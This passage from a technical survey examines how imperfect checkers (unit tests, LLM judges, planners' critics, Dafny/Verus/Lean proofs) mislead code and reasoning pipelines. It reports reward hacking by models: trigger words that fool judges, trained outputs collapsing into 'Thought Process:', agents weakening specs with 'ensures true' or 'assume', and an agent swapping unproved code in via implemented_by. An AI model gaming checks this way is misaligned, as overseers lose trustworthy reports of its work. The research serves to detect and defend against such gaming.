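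Sampling until the checker accepts a candidate does not raise this share. Each attempt has probability pt of ending the search with a correct candidate and probability (1 − p)f of ending it with a wrong one. Rejections do not change these probabilities, so a candidate accepted after many attempts is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, for N attempts, the probability of delivering a correct candidate is exactly the share above multiplied by the probability that the checker accepts at least one candidate. In the example with p = 0.01, ten attempts deliver a correct candidate about 8 per cent of the time and a wrong one 38 per cent. With a hundred attempts, the figures are 17 and 83 per cent.

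If the proposer cannot produce a correct answer to a task, every acceptance is false. With f = 0.01, the checker will then accept at least one of a hundred independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula for a single accepted candidate holds for any collection of tasks, provided p, t and f are measured on that same collection. The results about repeated attempts also assume that attempts at a task are independent and that the three rates stay the same across attempts.

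Repeated sampling does worse than the formula suggests because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl et al. model this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. A sampled program is correct with probability 0.87 on the 58 per cent of tasks that are easy, and 0.13 on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is then correct 84 per cent of the time. The first attempt finishes most easy tasks, so the second is mostly spent on hard ones, and a program accepted there is correct only 58 per cent of the time. By the third attempt, the figure is 42 per cent.

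An average f also doesn't show how false acceptances are distributed across tasks. At a rate of 1 per cent, every wrong candidate might have its own small chance of passing, or the checker might accept every wrong answer on one task in a hundred and none on the others. In the second case, a hundred tries at a random task would have only a 1 per cent chance of producing any false acceptance, but on an affected task the first wrong answer would pass.

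Training against the checker breaks the assumption more thoroughly. It makes accepted candidates more common, including wrong ones, so f, the share of wrong candidates that pass, can rise even though the checker hasn't changed. If f and t are both 1, the formula reduces to p, and an acceptance carries no information. A false-acceptance rate measured before training therefore gives no assurance about the trained model.

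### Resampling against weak tests

In 2023, the EvalPlus project made the gap between passing tests and being correct easy to measure by generating many more tests for existing programming tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that EvalPlus expanded the HumanEval benchmark's tests 80-fold, which lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 28.9 per cent. EvalPlus also exposed errors in 11 per cent of HumanEval's reference solutions.

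Stroebl et al. used the original tests as the checker and the EvalPlus tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the EvalPlus tests. For several models, the share that passed was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Resampling cannot raise that share, so no amount of computing would let those models match one attempt by GPT-4o. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

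The researchers then gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the attempts carried no penalty. At this penalty, an accepted program has a positive expected value only if its probability of being correct is above 80 per cent. In the model with easy and hard tasks, the first attempt clears this threshold but the second does not. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91 per cent and it is best to make no attempts.

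Iyengar measured f, the proportion of wrong programs that pass the tests, on the same benchmark, HumanEval. Across 17 models, f rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. This does not contradict the results from Stroebl's team, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. If a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, about 3 per cent of its accepted programs are wrong. For a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, the share is about 12 per cent. Because f varies with the model, a measurement for one proposer does not carry over to another.

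The extended tests are imperfect too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original MBPP tests but failed the EvalPlus ones, and confirmed that the program was wrong in 48 per cent of them. Stroebl and his colleagues removed 57 MBPP tasks that showed signs of faulty tests, so this problem should affect their figures less, though it probably still affects them.

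### Wrong patches that pass in SWE-bench

Real software projects have larger test suites than HumanEval, but their developers wrote the tests to catch their own mistakes. In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project and writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's existing tests and the tests the developers added with their own fix.

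*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes these tests as necessary but insufficient, and identifies two kinds of weakness. Some tests never run the code that the patch affects, while others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. To strengthen a suite, the SWE-ABS method first writes tests for the unexercised code. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the suite, and adds tests to reject them.

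An earlier audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), also found wrong patches among those that passed every developer test. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4 per cent failed because the model had made additional, faulty changes to the program's behaviour. In other cases, vague issue descriptions misled the tools. A better test suite cannot fix that problem, because the request does not specify what the program should do.

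A 2026 audit by Rajan searched for wrong patches that pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single attempt per task found one on 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset. An attacker that kept trying found one on 28.5 per cent. These figures measure how many tasks a wrong patch can pass, not how many accepted patches are wrong. A model that is not searching for such patches might never write one. A model under training has more opportunity to find one. Zhang notes that Rajan also found inflated pass rates on vulnerable tasks across 134 public submissions.

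Repairing the tests automatically can introduce the opposite error, rejecting correct patches. In Rajan's audit, 61.9 per cent of the tests that language models wrote as repairs were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

### Language models as judges

Model judges are most useful for responses that nobody can write a test for, such as medical explanations or essays. Their reliability is easier to measure in mathematics, where the right answers are known. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey compared two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based program that compared final answers rejected 10.4 per cent of correct responses, often because of their format, and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct responses and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

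Some judges also accept text that contains no answer. Researchers submitted single symbols, such as a colon, and stock openings like "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and o1 6 per cent, though all four models are now old. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of these responses.

Asking several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as they tend to do. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight approved a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate of 51 per cent, at least six would have approved about 15 per cent of them.

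Whether a majority vote makes an acceptance more trustworthy depends on the ratio f/t. Dividing the top and bottom of the acceptance formula by pt gives

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t)).

For a given proposer, the share of accepted candidates that are correct therefore rises only if f/t falls. On MATH-500, replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised t from 0.931 to 0.955 and f from 0.507 to 0.534, so f/t rose slightly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change multiplied t by 1.07 and f by 0.75, so f/t fell, and the success rate with 64 candidates per question rose by 4.8 percentage points. Voting amplifies whichever verdict is more common among the judges, and for wrong answers that verdict was correct more often on GPQA than on MATH-500.

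### Training with a noisy checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same problem and a checker gives each a reward, usually 1 or 0. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The DeepSeek models that exploited a fault in Lean's front end were trained on such rewards.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the checker makes random errors. If a correct answer earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns f, the effect of training depends on the difference, J = t − f. If J is positive, training favours correct answers, and noise mainly slows it down. If J is zero, the rewards provide no learning signal, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. They added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python and observed the predicted change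 at J = 0.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also suggests that moderate random noise does little harm. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. On 90 other problems, scored without noise, the model stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 achieved with noise-free training at noise rates up to 20 per cent. It lost about 2 points at 30 per cent and substantially more from 40 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than these small differences. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

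Plesner and his co-authors drew new random errors each time the model met a problem, so no particular wrong answer was reliably rewarded. They acknowledge that this does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a judge model that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 using the real tests. Each judge had only one training run.

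In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of persistent errors by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and building specific faults into an otherwise correct checker. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about training step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model produced, and improvement stalled because almost every answer earned the same reward.

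Other versions accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, though its accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number instead of the code's output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6 per cent for a model trained with the correct checker. The initial false-acceptance rate did not predict which faults would do the most damage. Consulting a correct checker at every second step prevented the collapse in accuracy, but the model kept using the trigger word.

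Zhang ran a similar test on errors that nobody had planted. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with EvalPlus tests (about 105 per task), and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. Zhang estimated with 95 per cent confidence that this gap was no more than 0.75 points.

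The weak tests made persistent errors, but the model did not learn to exploit them. The rate of false acceptances was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, so no single trick, such as writing "python", earns a reward on every task. Zhang's result covers small models and short training runs, and two other small models gave similar results.

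Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting studies by arguing that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model being trained can find an error and reproduce it. Language models used as judges are vulnerable because one phrase can trigger a false approval on many questions. In one experiment in their survey, 94 per cent of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

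Correlated errors also make noise harder to correct for. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's errors on answers to the same problem tend to occur together, although differences in difficulty may explain part of this. A correction based only on overall error rates does not account for this correlation. Adding checkers to a vote does not address it, because the errors are correlated across answers in a training group.

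### Planning with a sound checker or a model critic

Planning tasks let researchers compare a sound checker with a model judge while keeping the proposer the same. A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead from a starting state to a goal. Planning researchers write each action's preconditions and effects in a formal language called PDDL. A program called VAL follows a plan step by step, checking that each action's preconditions hold and that the final state meets the goal. In the simple tasks used here, nothing is random and the starting state is fixed, so a plan has only one execution, and checking it is far easier than verifying a program for every input.

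Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati used GPT-4 as both planner and critic in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). The critic accepted a notable number of wrong plans, and the system did worse than one with a sound checker.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to use a limited number of colours and give connected points different ones. In Blocksworld, it had to stack blocks in a required order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. "Resampling" means that GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 25 times, with no feedback, until the sound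 checker accepted an answer. The two columns with feedback allowed up to 15 rounds.

| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Sound checker, yes-or-no feedback | Sound checker, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

The sound checker improved results in every domain, while GPT-4's criticism helped only in Blocksworld. Much of the damage came from false alarms. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. It accepted 6.5 per cent of the wrong colourings but only 4.2 per cent of the correct ones. If these rates applied to GPT-4's own first attempts, of which 16 per cent were right, only 11 per cent of the colourings it approved would be right, a lower share than among the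 attempts as a whole.

Stechly and her co-authors conclude that most of the benefit comes from testing many guesses with a sound checker, and that detailed feedback adds little. Their own figures include one large exception in Blocksworld, where telling GPT-4 which action was the first to fail raised its success rate from 60 to 87 per cent.

### LLM-Modulo and reasoning models

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, turned these findings into a general design. A language model proposes a plan, and each of several critics checks it against a different requirement. If any critic rejects the plan, the system sends the feedback to the model, which tries again. The user receives a plan only after every critic has approved it. Soundness comes from the critics, while completeness depends on whether the model can generate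 a suitable plan.

The guarantee covers only the requirements that have sound critics, and it assumes that the formal description of the world those critics use is correct. A plan can pass VAL and fail in practice if the description omits a precondition. The LLM-Modulo design also lets language models help write these descriptions, which would bring the models back into the trusted base. Kambhampati and his colleagues therefore want people to check and refine a description before the critics rely on it.

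*SokoBench* (2026) divided the work differently for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. A reasoning model translated each puzzle into PDDL, using action rules that people had written and checked. A parser confirmed that the translation was well formed, and a conventional planner then solved it. The planner's answer is correct for the puzzle the model wrote, so if the model misplaces a wall, a valid plan may not solve the original puzzle.

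Since 2024, language models have become much better at finding plans themselves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 with all meaningful names replaced by random strings. These results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan, though the models needed far more computing than the conventional planners.

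Better language models do not remove the need for a checker. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded the invalid ones, because a language model can still return a wrong plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) had already combined OpenAI's early reasoning models with external verifiers. The combination solved more problems than the models alone and guaranteed that the plans it returned were correct. In the acceptance formula, a better proposer raises p, while VAL makes f zero.

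Model critics may have improved as well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that reached up to 90 per cent recall and 100 per cent precision when judging plans. At 100 per cent precision, every plan the critic accepted in the test was good, but it could still accept a bad one later. The survey also warns that a model may justify its own unsafe plan when asked to criticise it.

### When an unsound checker is worth using

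An unsound checker can safely reduce a sound checker's work by filtering candidates first. With p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.05, quick tests would cut a thousand candidates to about 60, including all ten correct ones. The sound checker then examines only those 60, and its acceptance is as strong a guarantee as it would be without the tests. If t is below 1, the filter loses some correct candidates, but it cannot cause a false acceptance. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that researchers in LLM planning have mostly used VAL itself to filter or repair plans and to clean datasets, and rarely as a reward in training.

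Filtering can do harm when no sound checker follows it. Iyengar examined a model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. With only one patch per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because it discarded correct patches with nothing to replace them. The best policy was no filter with one patch per issue, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

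Ranking is useful when somebody has to choose one candidate and no sound checker exists. On MATH-500, choosing the answer scored highest by Weaver, which combines many judges and scoring models, was correct 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for accepting or rejecting answers with judges. On GPQA, Weaver reached only about 43 per cent, below the 46 to 49 per cent from a single judge call. Iyengar therefore recommends comparing the methods on a small set of problems with known answers before choosing one. The set has to resemble the intended task and include candidates from the proposer that will be used.

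Tests are also good at finding faults, because a failed test supplies a counterexample. If the expected result is right, the failure proves that the program is wrong, so a suite can be sound for False while being unsound for True. A model judge's objection doesn't prove that the program is wrong, but it may suggest an input to try. If the program fails on that input, the failure is a counterexample even if the judge's reasoning was wrong.

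## Programs written by language models with machine-checked proofs

A language model can write a program together with a proof about it, instead of relying on tests. Researchers call this verified code generation, or vericoding. The model receives a formal specification, or only a description in English, and must return a program that a checker accepts. Acceptance shows that the program meets the specification. But the specification may not express what the user wanted, and the running program may depend on unverified code.

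### How Dafny, Verus and Lean check a program

A function's specification usually consists of a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the inputs. In Dafny and Verus (which handles a subset of Rust), programmers write these conditions beside the code with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`. They also supply loop invariants and sometimes intermediate steps. The verifier translates all of this into logical formulas called verification conditions, for example that an index stays inside its array. It accepts the program if an SMT solver proves every formula.

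Both verifiers check one function at a time. When one function calls another, the verifier proves that the call meets the called function's precondition and then assumes the called function's postcondition. This keeps proofs manageable, but one unproved postcondition can invalidate the proofs of all the functions that rely on it.

Dafny's ordinary integers are unbounded, while Verus works with Rust's machine integers, so a Verus proof must also rule out overflow. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, give this as one reason models do worse with Verus.

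In Lean, the specification is usually a separate theorem about the program, such as "for every x that meets the precondition, f(x) meets the postcondition". The model writes the function f and a proof of the theorem, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

In all three languages, if a sound checker accepts a file that contains no unproved assumptions, the program's output meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. The proof does not cover other inputs.

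### A sorting program that returns an empty list

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of integers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. In Dafny, a model could answer with this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
    b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires b[i] to be at most b[j] whenever position i comes before position j. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no elements to be out of order. Dafny correctly accepts the program, because it meets this specification on every input.

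The user can rule out the program that returns an empty list by adding a second postcondition, `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset records how many times each value occurs but not the order, so this clause requires the output to be a permutation of the input. An empty list contains neither value from the input [3, 1], so Dafny now rejects the program. The checker is sound in both cases, and only the specification has changed.

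Other additions would still allow wrong outputs. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input would allow [0, 0] for [3, 1], and requiring the same set of values would allow [1, 2] for [2, 1, 2]. With the permutation clause, each list of integers has exactly one acceptable output.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of textbook algorithms, uses the same idea to audit specifications. For a selection of hard problems, it shows that removing any one clause would allow unwanted behaviour. It also notes that a sorting specification does not determine the method. Bubble sort and merge sort both meet it, although merge sort is far faster on long lists.

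### Accepted files that prove too little

A precondition can be so strict that it excludes the inputs that matter. If a sorting function requires sorted input, a program that returns the input unchanged meets both postconditions. A contradictory precondition excludes every input, so any program is vacuously correct.

The simplest test for this is whether the precondition admits ordinary inputs. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) went further in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. For each problem, they had a language model write a program that generates test inputs, and they required a Verus proof that these inputs always meet the precondition.

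A contradictory postcondition does less harm, because no program can meet it and the search for a proof fails. But it makes a benchmark unfair, so *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of larger Lean projects, lets agents submit a formal proof that a specification cannot be satisfied. These submissions helped expose several errors that human reviewers had missed.

A model that can edit the whole file can replace a difficult postcondition with `ensures true`, which every program meets. Fixing the specification in advance prevents this. Bursuc and colleagues let models fill in only marked gaps. Vero's grading program inserts the text from the permitted regions into a fresh copy of the project, which discards any other edits.

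When the model writes the specification itself, there is no original to compare it with, and the postcondition may be missing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. In 1,640 attempts at HumanEval problems using Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the files, but only 5.3 per cent of the accepted files contained any postcondition. The example in the system's prompt also had no postcondition.

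Dafny had still checked that these programs were well formed and would terminate, and 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. So most of the programs were probably right, but their proofs did not cover the output. Vempaty and colleagues propose a quick check that at least one postcondition refers to a definition in a separate specification file. They acknowledge that the check is only a rough guide, since it rejects a good postcondition written out in full and accepts a reference to a definition that is always true.

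Generated proofs may also contain unproved assumptions. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes a function meant to report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model ended its Verus code with an `assume` statement that every number is below the threshold, which is what it had to prove at that point, and Verus accepted the file. To catch such cases, the researchers compare the assumptions in the file before and after the model edits it. Verus also has a `--no-cheating` option that bans `assume` and similar constructs, which Xie and colleagues used for every proof in their benchmark.

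Lean's axiom listing exposes unfinished proofs and added axioms. Vero permits only the three standard axioms, a rule that led it to reject 368 results in its experiments. Most of the rejected results used native evaluation, which relies on the compiler, so their claims could well be true.

Some shortcuts do not appear in the axiom listing. When a specification uses ≤ for a type of number, Lean looks up what ≤ means for that type. If a model adds a definition that makes ≤ always true and gives it priority over the standard one, the specification's meaning changes while its text stays the same. Vero screens new definitions for this with fixed rules and a language model, which is a weaker defence than the axiom check.

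Verus's `external_body` marking raises a related problem, because it has the verifier accept a function's postcondition without checking the function's code. Real programs need something like it for operations such as reading a file, so a complete ban suits benchmarks better than real software. Developers can instead list every function marked this way and test each one separately.

Tests alone may not reveal that the code being run differs from the code that was proved correct. This happened while Vero was in development, when an agent was asked to find the length of the shortest path through a network. The agent defined its function as "whatever answer the specification requires", which made the proof trivial but gave the computer nothing to run. It then used Lean's `implemented_by` attribute to run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead. The algorithm matched the reference program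 on 20,440 generated networks, but the proof did not cover it. Vero now rejects any program in which an agent uses this attribute.

### Whether a specification matches the intent

Even if a model leaves the specification alone, the person or program that wrote it may have made a mistake. A specification should accept every right output and reject every wrong one, so one way to find mistakes is to test it on examples of both. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 189 programming tasks in Lean. If the task is to remove the third element of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], for example, the specification should accept [1, 2, 4, 5] and reject [1, 2, 4].

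Xie and colleagues converted 85 per cent of VeriContest's postconditions into programs to run such tests on a large scale. The wrong outputs exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the value is absent. The original postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative.

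Some errors survive these tests. Zhao and colleagues report that another group found mistakes in about 10 per cent of VERINA's specifications.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 Lean problems, sets a stricter test. The model has to write a specification from an English description and prove that it is equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference. The proof covers every case, but if the reference is wrong, the model's specification is wrong too.

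In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER's 161 references and found errors in 80. CLEVER's developers reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "every number i is a valid position in the list, and the element there is positive" is false for every list, because a large enough i is never a valid position. The author would have meant "for every number i, if i is a valid position in the list, then the element there is positive".

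Proving programs correct did not reliably expose the faulty references: agents using Claude Opus 4.6 proved that their programs met 34 of the faulty references. Another 13 problems had sound references but ambiguous descriptions, and the agents had formalised a reasonable interpretation that differed from the reference.

Sosso and colleagues also found a flaw in the equivalence test, which checks whether the same programs satisfy both specifications. Two specifications that no program can satisfy will pass, even if they have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Requiring a program that meets each specification would fix this.

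A model that sees an incorrect program may copy the program's mistake into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined generated specifications that allowed incorrect programs to pass verification. The faulty program had misled the model in more than half of these cases for each of the three models studied, and in 82 per cent for GPT-5.5. Fewer of the specifications were merely too weak. It is therefore safer to write the specification before the program, or at least without looking at the program.

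Vempaty and colleagues tried to estimate how often a verified program is nevertheless wrong. Their system requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11 per cent) and 229 of 1,545 (15 per cent) failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one explanation, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also have caused some failures.

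### Results on benchmarks

Published success rates have risen quickly, and they depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets and whether it can use the checker's error messages. The table shows the best results from six benchmarks, along with their main safeguards.

| Benchmark | Task | Best result | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding (2025) | Write a program and proof for a given specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean | Fixed specifications, scan for known shortcuts |
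| VERINA (2025) | Write code, specifications and proofs for 189 Lean tasks | 20% of proofs after up to 64 rounds of feedback | Right and wrong outputs to test specifications |
| CLEVER (2025) | Solve 161 Lean problems from English descriptions | 1 problem in 2025, 59 in 2026 | Proof of equivalence to a hidden specification |
| AlgoVeri (2026) | Implement and verify 77 textbook algorithms | 43% in Dafny, 25% in Verus, 14% in Lean | Language model reviews accepted solutions |
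| VeriContest (2026) | Write specifications, code and proofs for 1,006 Rust problems | 14% of proofs in one attempt, all proofs in a later Lean version | Ban on assumptions, wrong outputs to test specifications |
| Vero (2026) | Write and verify 43 Lean projects | 27 complete projects | Fixed specifications, permitted axioms, screening of definitions |

The vericoding benchmark is the largest, with 12,504 specifications. Its percentages count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, usually within five attempts. The best single model in Dafny, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 67.5 per cent. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand. They found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had specifications that a model had translated poorly from another language, so the proofs in these cases were valid but for a different task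 from the one intended.

The gaps between languages in that benchmark are partly due to differences in the tasks. AlgoVeri gives all three languages equivalent specifications, and models still do best in Dafny. It also uses a model to review accepted solutions, which removes many of them. With Gemini 3 Flash, Dafny accepted 56 per cent of the solutions, but only 40 per cent remained after review. Some of the rejected files contained assumptions that bypassed the proof. Others had valid proofs of a simpler, slower algorithm than the task asked for, which met the specification but not the English instructions.

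Proof writing was the weakest skill in VeriContest's original tests. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of the problems. When given the specification and the code, it produced an acceptable Verus proof in one attempt for only 13.8 per cent.

In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that agents using Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the specifications for every VeriContest problem. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier. The verifier turns the Rust code and specification for each problem into a Lean program and one or more theorems, for a total of 1,325 theorems. The agents took about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Lean's kernel accepted 71 per cent of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks, although the agents could also test proofs in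 Lean between checks.

Feedback explains part of the improvement. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. The model solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen the reference proofs in training, because they had been public since May 2026, but the Lean proofs had no published counterparts.

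The Lean proofs are about translated programs and restated specifications, so the translation belongs to the trusted base. To check it, the researchers ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust program's. They validated 658 of the 1,007 specifications with the benchmark's tests. For nearly all the rest, they relied on reviews, some of which covered only samples. They found no errors, but testing and review are weaker evidence than the kernel's check of the proofs.

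Larger projects are harder. Vero's 43 projects contain 2,705 specifications in total, and an agent completes a project only if it proves every specification in that project. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. Because the agent also wrote the code, the code may violate the specifications it did not prove. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

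### Clover's consistency checks

As models get better at proofs, checking specifications takes up more of the remaining effort. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an early system, tries to automate this check by comparing a program's code, its annotations (the precondition and postcondition) and its docstring, a description in English. It accepts the program only if all three agree.

It runs six checks, two for each pair of items. In one, Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 sees only one item and uses it to write a new version of another, which the system then compares with the original.

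This can expose a weak specification, as in the sorting example. Suppose the docstring is "sorts the list" but the postcondition requires only that the output be in order. Given the docstring alone, GPT-4 would probably write a postcondition that also requires the output to be a permutation of the input. Dafny could not prove the two postconditions equivalent, so Clover would reject the program.

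The comparisons vary in strength. Dafny compares two annotations by trying to prove them equivalent, so if Dafny is sound, it never accepts a pair that differs in meaning. The system compares two pieces of code by running them on five inputs, which can miss a difference. It compares docstrings by prompting GPT-4 to judge whether they describe the same behaviour, and GPT-4 often failed to detect missing information.

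Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 short textbook programs. For each one they wrote a correct version, consisting of code, annotations and a docstring, and four incorrect versions, in which they altered the annotations, the docstring, or two of the three parts together. The code still met its annotations in every incorrect version, so Dafny alone would have accepted all 240.

| Versions | Accepted with one try per check | Accepted with ten tries per check |
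|---|---|---|
| 60 correct | 45 (75%) | 52 (87%) |
| 240 incorrect | 0 | 0 |

Most of the false rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny code. In an outside collection, 33 programs were suitable for Clover. It accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine, six of which contained real errors.

These results are encouraging, but no theorem rules out a false acceptance. Each type of error had only 60 examples, so Clover could accept nearly 5 per cent of such programs and still plausibly accept none in the test. The researchers also chose the errors themselves. Individual checks missed many of them. When the annotations and docstring were both too weak, the most effective check rejected only 43 of the 60 programs with ten tries, and Clover caught the rest because they failed other checks.

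Clover also cannot detect a mistake that all three items share. If a user wants a list in descending order but the docstring, annotations and code all describe ascending order, the three still agree. The test set did not include errors of this kind.

### Faults outside the proof

A correct specification and a valid proof cover only part of a running system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Through testing and code review, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

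Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, found a similar pattern when testing lean-zip, a program that AI agents had written and verified (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes.me, 2026). The program is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem alone would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method.

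Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had been verified, then asked a Claude agent to look for security bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is strong evidence that the verification was worthwhile. It found two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser, which had no specification or proof. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes and crash the program. A theorem about the parser might have exposed this, but only if someone had thought to specify how it should handle a false size.

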